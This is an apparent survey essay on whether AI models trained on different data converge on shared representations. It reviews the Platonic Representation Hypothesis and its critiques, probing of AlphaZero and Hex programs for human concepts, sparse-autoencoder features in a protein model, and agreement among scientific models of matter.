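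Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, took the name of their hypothesis, that models with different data and training methods are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences would be different shadows of the same events, and more capable models would recover more of what casts them. (The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar prediction about concepts.)

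Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, because larger models are more likely to find the best one, and because neural networks favor simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealized world. In it, models that learn roughly as SimCLR does end up with a similarity between events a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

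The similarity between two events, measured as their pointwise mutual information, is positive when they occur together more often than chance. Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 2%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1%, so their similarity is log 2, or 0.69. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on sentences would learn the same similarities if both kinds of data recorded the same events.

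The proof requires every photograph and every sentence to identify its event completely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs and sentences don't. A sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the k other images nearest to it in the image model, with k = 10. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the neighbors were the same items. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, is

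$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\right|$$

where n is the number of items and each N<sub>k</sub>(i) is a set of k neighbors.

Suppose there are only four photographs, all taken from the side: a sedan, a pickup truck, a husky and a poodle. With k = 1, the sedan and the pickup are each other's nearest neighbors in both models, and so are the two dogs. All four neighbors match, so the score is 1. Picking neighbors at random would give an average score of k/(n − 1), or one third.

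Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain. CLIP overlapped with language models more than image-only models did, and further training on ImageNet labels reduced its overlap. This fits the claim that training on captions makes a model's structure more like that of text, although CLIP was also trained on different images than the image-only models.

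### Larger collections of images and captions

A collection of 1,024 items may be too small to reveal disagreements. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may pick the same neighbor only because the collection contains nothing closer.

Suppose we add four photographs of the same vehicles and dogs from the front to the example, and the image model gives more weight to the viewpoint while the language model gives more weight to the kind of thing shown.

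| Compared with the sedan seen from the side | Distance in the image model | Distance in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup from the side | 1 | 3 |
| Sedan from the front | 3 | 1 |
| Pickup from the front | 4 | 4 |
| Any dog | 10 or more | 10 or more |

The nearest neighbor is now the pickup from the side in one model and the sedan from the front in the other. If the dogs follow the same pattern, the score at k = 1 falls from 1 to 0, although neither model has changed. At k = 2 the score is 1 again, because both models still separate vehicles from dogs.

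Koepke and colleagues found much the same with real models. They compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA and enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Most of the matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. When they let k grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable.

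Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this collapse to the change of scale, since ten neighbors cover a much smaller region in a denser collection. They measured a similar fall on COCO, from a median of 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But in the same experiment, the overlap between two vision models fell much more slowly, and the overlap between language models trained from different random seeds hardly fell at all. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Vision and language models therefore mostly disagree on close neighbors, even though models of the same kind can agree on them.

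Short captions might explain this, so Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models, measured by representational similarity analysis, then reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models.

They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. That is probably too simple, because agreement on the order of distances within single ImageNet classes reached 77–85% of the level for vision models. Text models therefore capture some of the finer visual differences when a caption describes them.

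### Why raw scores can rise without convergence

Another common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It compares whole tables of similarities, as representational similarity analysis does, but uses their sizes instead of their ranks. Researchers subtract the average representation from each item's representation, then multiply every pair of vectors to fill a table A for one model and a table B for the other. The score is

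$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 when the two models' similarity tables are proportional. Its sums include each item's similarity to itself, which can produce a high score without any real agreement. Suppose each model represents every item by a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others. Neither model treats any two items as more alike than any other two, but the tables are proportional, so CKA is 1 and would stay 1 if the captions were shuffled.

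Real models are less extreme, but the problem grows with the number of dimensions they use. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA under random pairings as

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{n-1}$$

where r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 items and 100 effective dimensions in each model, chance gives 0.10. If the language model grows to 400 effective dimensions, chance gives 0.20, so the score can rise although the models agree no more than before.

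*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a second source of inflation. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 100. Larger models usually have more layers as well as more dimensions.

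To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold τ that chance seldom exceeds. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

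They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After correction, CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbor overlap's correlation stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. However, Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbors out of 1,024 is still a broad neighborhood.

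Shi and colleagues think the correction may have removed too much. Its threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance score, even if the real agreement is in other layers. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four families.

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
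| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Two of the families, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, have only three sizes each, so their trends could be due to chance. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

Their results also cast doubt on the trend in neighbor overlap. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values in the representations before comparing them. Without clipping, the trend among BLOOMZ models at middle layers changed from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap, and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. The evidence that vision and language models agree to some extent is therefore much stronger than the evidence that larger models agree more.

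*Structure over Geometry* (2026) proposed a different measure of overall agreement, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbor, so this measure adds little information beyond neighbor overlap.

### Higher similarity among untrained models

Shuffling captions removes agreement due to chance, but two models can also agree because they process their inputs in similar ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions of the same models with random parameters. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared design of the networks, and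 that training makes models less similar.

The CKA figures weren't corrected against random pairings, so the number of dimensions may have inflated both. But neighbor overlap was also higher in untrained models (0.592) than in trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01. This is probably because even an untrained network preserves patterns in its input. Two problems with many words in common may get similar representations in any network of this kind, even one that hasn't learned what the words mean.

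This seriously weakens similarity between language models as evidence that they have learned the same things. It matters less for comparisons between vision and language models, which Usama and Chang didn't test. A photograph and its caption share no words or pixels, so an untrained vision network and an untrained language network would show little similarity.

### Better captions and different training pairs

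Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original Wikipedia images. Models that outperformed those in the 2024 study on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not show the further rise in overlap that the study's trend predicted. The same was true of base models alone, so post-training doesn't explain the result.

The captions may be partly responsible. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several collections. With the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge exam and its neighbor overlap was 0.46. With the detailed, human-written captions in the DOCCI collection, the correlation was 0.66, and correcting against random pairings didn't change it. It was still 0.59 after another model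 shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone can't explain the difference. Scores on mathematics problems had no significant correlation with overlap.

Better captions also raised the overlap. DINO models and language models specialized for comparing texts scored above 0.3 on DOCCI and COCO, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. They agreed with each other more than CLIP's image and text networks did, though CLIP's loss doesn't require its two networks to rank non-matching items in the same order. These scores also come from ten neighbors among 1,024 items, so they don't show agreement on close neighbors.

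Agreement also depends on which inputs training treats as equivalent. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved that, under idealized conditions, an image model and a text model learn the same representation up to a rotation if each trains on pairs of observations of the same scenes. For example, the image model could train on two photographs of each scene and the text model on two descriptions of it. An image model trained on pairs of crops from the same photograph may use part of its representation for lighting and viewpoint, which the crops share but captions don't determine.

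A language model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning, and the two parts share an author's style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained a 109-million-parameter text model to match texts about the same scene, using the texts that accompany 940 million web images. Its overlap with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. On the same texts, ordinary next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training examples to reach a given overlap.

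This makes it less likely that any large enough model will arrive at the same structure regardless of how it learns. The text model did best when its designers chose to train it on what people write about pictures and to use a loss that trained it to ignore differences in wording.

### Moving a concept from one model to another

A stronger sign of shared structure would be a concept that still works after researchers move it into another model. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tried this using the direction in a model's representation that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They calculated it as

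$$v = J^{\top}u$$

where u is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output. J is a table of derivatives, averaged over many texts, that describes how small changes at an earlier layer affect the final one. The directions for all words make up what they call the model's Jacobian space.

Researchers looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's directions for words into another's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can work only if the words already have a similar arrangement in both models. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on other words. For example, they took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. When they added the result to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model's answer changed from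 "dog" to "elephant".

Across four source models and 24 pairs of objects, such changes succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own directions and 51% for rotated GloVe vectors. Simple statistics about which words occur together therefore capture much of the arrangement, but the language models add a good deal to it. When the researchers altered only one half of a picture showing two dogs, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of tests.

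This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the transferred direction changes what the receiving model does. But Qwen3-VL learned from pictures combined with text, so language could have given it the same arrangement. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. A language model's rotated direction raised the score of the intended class, but had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. For transfers from a classifier to a language model, the figure was 20%. The classifiers had also learned 1,000 categories that people chose and named.

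The Jacobian spaces of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels, did not match those of language models. A match would have been the best evidence for a source of agreement other than language. After the researchers added a simple classifier to give the DINO models outputs, their neighbor overlap was 0.140, below the 0.174 for networks with random parameters in their main layers. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a match seems to require a model trained all the way to a meaningful output. In these experiments, that output was human words or categories.

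### Human choices in photographs and text

After these corrections, image-only and text-only models still partly agree about which things belong together. This agreement depends more on what a picture shows than on its surface features. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) measured how well the representations of one kind of model could predict those of the other. Turning the photographs gray or rotating them by 15 degrees did not reduce the match, but removing the main objects or the background did. When they compared pairs of AI-generated pictures made from the same prompt, the pictures that people preferred matched the prompt better in the models' representations.

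The shared structure therefore seems to follow human judgments, and people could have influenced it by photographing things that interest them, which tend to be things they also write about. They photograph dogs far more often than patches of bare ground, for example, and usually keep the whole animal in the frame. Koepke and colleagues describe broad agreement between the models as "expected from overlapping internet data".

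In the proof by Huh and colleagues, idealized models learn which events occur together in the data. If people decide which events to photograph and describe, two models can converge on the statistics of what people record without converging on those of the world. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that large data sets lead models to similar useful structures. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

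The tests are similarly biased toward what people put in captions. Each item is a picture someone chose to caption, and the language model receives only the caption. A useful distinction that the image model has learned but that has no name can only lower the overlap, so the scores can't show how many such distinctions the model has learned.

Human selection of what to photograph probably doesn't explain all of the agreement between vision and language models. Huh and colleagues derived an arrangement of colors from how often colors occur together in photographs, and it resembled both human color perception and the arrangement that language models learn from text. Photographers choose their subjects but have much less control over how colors vary across a surface. Some human influence remains, though, because cameras record color in channels designed for human eyes.

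The results still count against the claim that human-like concepts need language, because DINOv2 learned part of the structure found in text without training on captions. They are much weaker evidence that a model would learn that structure from pictures that no person had framed or selected. Models of molecules and proteins allow a cleaner comparison, because their data depend less on what people choose to photograph or describe.

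## Case studies of models trained without human language

Image models that learn without captions still learn from photographs that people chose to take. AlphaZero, however, learned chess without examples chosen by people, using only the rules and games against itself.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose AlphaZero because it learned chess without human data. Earlier researchers had found human concepts inside image and language models, but those models had learned from human data, and the image classifiers had also learned from human labels. None of those models outperformed people either, so human-like concepts might exist only in weaker systems. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person when its network is combined with a search program.

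### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses both to explore how the game might continue. The network then learns to match the moves the search favored and the results of the games. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network over a million training steps. They studied the 20 layers of its main part, each representing a position with 16,384 numbers.

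Many of the human concepts the researchers tested came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions using rules its programmers wrote. These include material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety. The researchers added 116 others, most of them simpler, such as whether a player has a pinned piece. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on the weights made each probe rely on only a few of the layer's numbers.

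For concepts with a numerical value, they measured the probe's accuracy on new positions by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where c<sub>m</sub> is the concept's value in position m, ĉ<sub>m</sub> is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Early in training, Stockfish's overall score for a position was almost unpredictable from the network. By 64,000 steps, r<sup>2</sup> was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, so the squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average.

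The researchers also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result, which shows more directly how its judgments relate to those concepts. The table combines both kinds of evidence with changes in the moves the network favored.

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 16,000 | Material begins to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network comes to favor standard opening moves |
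| 32,000 and later | King safety, threats and mobility also predict the estimate, and probes for many concepts improve quickly |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess manuals |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, reached similar conclusions from games between the saved versions before he saw the other results. He noticed that the 16,000-step version had only a crude understanding of what the pieces are worth, while the 32,000-step version understood it well. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

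Some concepts are easy to recover from the input because it lists each kind of piece separately. But probes for many others did better on the network's inner layers than on the input, so the network must have partly computed those concepts itself. For example, probes could tell more accurately in later layers whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run produced much the same concepts at much the same stages.

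AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those in human chess. The earliest recorded human games nearly all open by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other openings over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike and gradually narrowed them down. Separate training runs also settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening. Two of four runs strongly preferred one reply and two preferred another, and the replies are about equally good in chess theory. The simulated agents that learned color categories separately also diverged when several solutions worked about equally well.

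AlphaZero is strong evidence against the claim that human-like concepts depend on language, at least for concepts that help to win at chess. It also fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, since people and AlphaZero arrived at many of the same distinctions independently. The case leaves open whether training on language would have made AlphaZero's concepts even more human-like. Chess may be an unusually favorable case, because players developed their concepts to win games, which is also what AlphaZero was trained to do.

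### What the chess probes left unexplained

Probes did poorly on some concepts at every stage, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a bishop, and scored near zero on a few others. Most of these concepts involved pawns. The network may not represent them. It may also spread the information across many squares, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces, and a probe that can use only a few numbers could miss it.

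Other concepts, including Stockfish's measures of threats and material imbalance, became less predictable in the later layers of well-trained networks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information for intermediate steps and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

A probe's errors can also reflect a real difference between the two programs. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's predictions of Stockfish's overall score were furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for a capture in progress, because its search plays out the exchange before applying them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for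 the capture.

To look beyond their list of human concepts, the researchers also broke down each layer's activity into 36 patterns without using the list. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that matched the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Most of those in later layers remained unexplained. They could be unfamiliar concepts, combinations of familiar ones, or artifacts of using the wrong number of patterns.

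### Dead cells in Hex

A study of another board game shows that a trained network may represent a human concept poorly if the concept brings it little reward. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style program on nine concepts that players learn. One is the bridge, a pattern of two pieces that can be joined in two ways, so the opponent can't separate them by blocking one.

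The researchers trained linear probes on boards with and without each concept. To measure selectivity, they scrambled the cells consistently, which preserved the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They then trained probes on the scrambled boards and subtracted their accuracy from the original probes' accuracy. They also tested whether the program could use each concept. For the bridge, they built boards on which the program would win only if it correctly answered an attack on the bridge. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts of this kind to win.

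The program did worse with dead cells and captured cells than with other concepts. A dead cell can't affect the result whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead. Players can prove that certain cells are dead and should never waste a move on them. The probes detected these concepts less clearly than the others, and at the end of training the program still made useless moves in 25% of the tests.

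Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change who wins. The concept is presumably more useful to people, because ruling out cells leaves them fewer moves to think about. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that systems will agree less on concepts that depend on the thinker's own limits. But the Hex case also shows that a concept can be valid, even provable, without being useful enough for every learner to acquire.

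### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can transfer to another to help with a task. They began with game positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a large gap at AlphaZero's level.

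In each position, AlphaZero's search compares sequences of moves, or lines. Schut and colleagues assumed that when the search prefers one line to another, a concept explains why. Let z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the network's representation of the position after t moves of the preferred line, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> its representation after t moves of a worse line. They searched for a sparse vector v, with most of its entries close to zero, that satisfies

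$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. The preferred line passes through (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 0), and the worse line through (2, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 2). The vector (0, 1, 0) works because the preferred line scores higher on both moves, 5 to 3 and then 6 to 2. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) fail on the second move. In practice, many vectors can satisfy one comparison, so the researchers used several worse lines that branched off at different points. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that explain what a plan prevents.

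"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" tested its method on concepts that people had already labeled. On new positions, the inequality held 99% of the time for vectors representing the presence of particular pieces and 92% of the time for vectors representing strategic themes. Adding a theme's vector to AlphaZero's representation also improved its moves in puzzles on that theme. This intervention is better evidence that AlphaZero uses human concepts than the earlier probes were.

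### Filters for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove those that weren't useful in other positions, Schut and colleagues tested whether a student network could learn each concept from AlphaZero. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student on some example positions by minimizing the KL divergence between its move probabilities and AlphaZero's, then tested it on others.

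Because training on good moves of any kind might help, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's test positions. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For those that remained, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 passes through self-play.

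The next filter tested whether a concept was new to human chess. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They then extracted a set of basic directions from each group of representations. For each concept, they measured how well the first k directions from each set could reproduce v, and defined

$$\text{novelty}(k) = E_{\text{human}}(k) - E_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

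where E is the reconstruction error. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games did better for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

The same comparison gave a rough measure of how varied the two sets of games were. In the layer the researchers used most, AlphaZero's representations of its own games spanned 8,269 independent directions and its representations of human games spanned 7,857, although the input positions were about equally varied. The 5% difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. It doesn't show that people lack the corresponding concepts, because players may understand a plan they seldom choose. The human count would also miss any human distinction that AlphaZero's network doesn't represent.

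### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

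| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. All four improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the final set may have been easier. The study also had no control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, as the student test had with random positions. The grandmasters may therefore have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts.

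In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster instead moved the bishop directly to the square where AlphaZero's ended up. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed. In one continuation, White could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but White would be losing after the same trade if the pawn had not advanced. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept this puzzle illustrates before the lesson and two of four afterward.

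AlphaZero combines ideas that chess players already know, such as provoking pawn moves, exposed kings and queen sacrifices, in ways that seem new. Schut and colleagues found that it generally gives less weight than people do to the value of pieces and more to space and active pieces. It also switches readily between the two sides of the board. Much of the difference between AlphaZero and people may therefore come from how they weight shared concepts, as with the image models that matched human judgments much better after a linear transformation.

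AlphaZero also gains nothing by simplifying a winning position, since it doesn't get tired and its training doesn't reward quick wins. People often choose a safer move to reduce the risk of a mistake. As with dead cells in Hex, some of the remaining disagreement comes from human limits that the machine doesn't share.

### Concepts that the filters exclude

The study is a poor way to find out whether AlphaZero has concepts that people can't understand. A concept that no student could learn from examples would have failed the teaching test, however much AlphaZero relied on it. The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design and much of the same experience, so a concept could have passed because it suited that design, even if people couldn't understand it.

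Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their search could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in a layer, and that they assumed one concept explains each plan. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a later puzzle on the same concept. The concept involved advancing pawns and keeping pieces active despite having less material, even though this left the king somewhat less safe. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

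The study shows that AlphaZero has some ideas that were unfamiliar to top players and that they could partly learn, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are like this. The 97.6% of vectors that failed the teaching test can't be used to estimate how many of its concepts are alien, because many of those vectors were familiar or useless elsewhere.

### Features of a protein model

Protein sequences depend much less on human purposes than chess does. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually drawn from 20 kinds, and evolution determined their order. ESM-2 is called a protein language model because of its training method, which is to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. It learns from protein sequences, not human language.

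In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. They expanded the 320 numbers in each of its six layers into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists label parts of proteins, such as metal-binding sites.

Simon and Zou used a more lenient version of the F<sub>1</sub> score than the one used for image features, counting a labeled region as found if the feature responded anywhere in it. A labeled region may be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may respond to only one or two of them. One feature responded to two positions in each region of a certain type and never outside such regions. Because it covered only 1.1% of the labeled amino acids, its ordinary F<sub>1</sub> would be about 0.02, but its score under the lenient version was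 1.

With this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer scored above 0.5 for some Swiss-Prot concept, and these features covered 143 concepts. At most 46 of a layer's original numbers did, covering 15 concepts. The matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. When the researchers shuffled the model's parameters and repeated the procedure, hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids, but none matched the biological concepts.

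These figures also mean that about 18 features matched each concept on average. Many features represent finer distinctions than the human labels do. In one group, three features responded to different parts of the site where enzymes called kinases bind other molecules. Other features were broader than the labels. Two features responded generally to cylinder-shaped proteins called beta barrels, while a related feature responded almost only to a specific type of beta barrel.

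Across all the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts labeled fewer than 20% of the features, but many of the others could still be described in words. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The descriptions worked about as well for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

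Some features pointed to patterns that the Swiss-Prot database had not labeled. One responded to a known pattern called a Nudix box in a protein without that label, and another database confirmed that the pattern was there. Another feature suggested binding sites in proteins that had no such labels, though biologists would have to confirm these.

The description test has limits. Simon and Zou left out features that responded strongly to too few proteins, and these may include some of the hardest to name. Predicting which proteins activate a feature is also easier than explaining what it detects, since a description could correctly name a family of proteins but miss what the feature picks out within them. The results show that a model trained without biology text can learn many categories that biologists use, but they don't establish what many other features represent.

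### Convergence among models of matter

If the physical world determines which concepts are useful, models that learn about matter from different kinds of data should represent it similarly. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some process the positions of atoms in space, while others process SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text (ethanol is CCO). They measured similarity mainly with a version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) that focuses on nearest neighbors.

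There was some agreement on small molecules between models that process strings and models that process atomic positions, with scores higher than any that earlier researchers had found between vision and language models. Scores between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice the best scores between the two kinds of small-molecule model.

Edamadaka and colleagues found that models with smaller errors at predicting the energy of materials had representations more like those of the best model. They take this as a sign that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality. But the test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that was part of the best model's training data. Other models trained on OMat24 would tend to predict its energies well and also resemble the best model, even if they had learned nothing universal. The trend also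 appears within families of related models, which makes shared training data a less complete explanation.

Other results in the study suggest that models' representations depend at least as much on the training data as on the world those data describe. On familiar kinds of material, models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than models with the same design and different data. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly, and their representations became similar because those representations left out much of the relevant information. High agreement can therefore be a sign that models are missing the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet represent a truly universal structure. The workshop version, also titled *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, covered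 49 models and called the agreement across input types "modest" for molecules and materials.

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, studied seven models that predict the forces and energies of atoms. The models' raw representations differed, but describing each atom's surroundings relative to a fixed set of reference atoms brought the representations into a common space. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, reports that this method can also detect when further training on a single task has collapsed a model's representation. Narrow training can evidently destroy structure that a model shared with others, though this doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to a language model.

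Models that share a common space may still differ in detail. Shi and colleagues point out that the same pair of models can pass one test of agreement and fail a stricter one. The seven models may arrange atomic surroundings in broadly the same way but differ in which ones they represent as most alike, as vision and language models do with photographs and captions.

Some of the agreement that Edamadaka and colleagues measured could also be due to chance, as with raw scores for vision and language models. Shared ancestry is another possible explanation for the agreement among protein models, which was the strongest. Many proteins descend from a common ancestor, and related proteins tend to have similar sequences and structures. A sequence model and a structure model could therefore agree just by grouping related proteins together, even if neither had learned how a sequence determines a structure.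 A fairer test would use unrelated proteins.

### Human choices in rules, notations and databases

None of these systems is completely free of human influence. People invented chess and Hex, and AlphaZero's designers gave its network a separate grid for each kind of piece, so the input already distinguished bishops from knights. McGrath and colleagues also tested it on positions from human games, where familiar concepts may be more common than in AlphaZero's own games.

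ESM-2 was trained on UniRef50, a database of sequences from organisms that people chose to study. Its input is also divided into amino acids, the units biochemists use, but this division is much less arbitrary than most human categories because cells build proteins from the same units. By contrast, chemists designed SMILES strings to show which atoms are bonded to which. Two models given the same strings may agree partly because the notation already makes similar molecules look similar. The 59 models included language models trained on human text, such as DeepSeek R1. When given SMILES strings, these language models agreed strongly with the chemistry models that use the same notation.

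A less obvious human choice is how to calculate the energies used to train models of materials. These energies came from approximate computer simulations, because exact quantum calculations are too slow for all but very small systems. Most of the materials models in the study learned from energies calculated with versions of the same approximation, PBE. The models' agreement could partly reflect that approximation, including its errors, instead of how atoms behave.

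## Comparisons of language models before and after reinforcement learning

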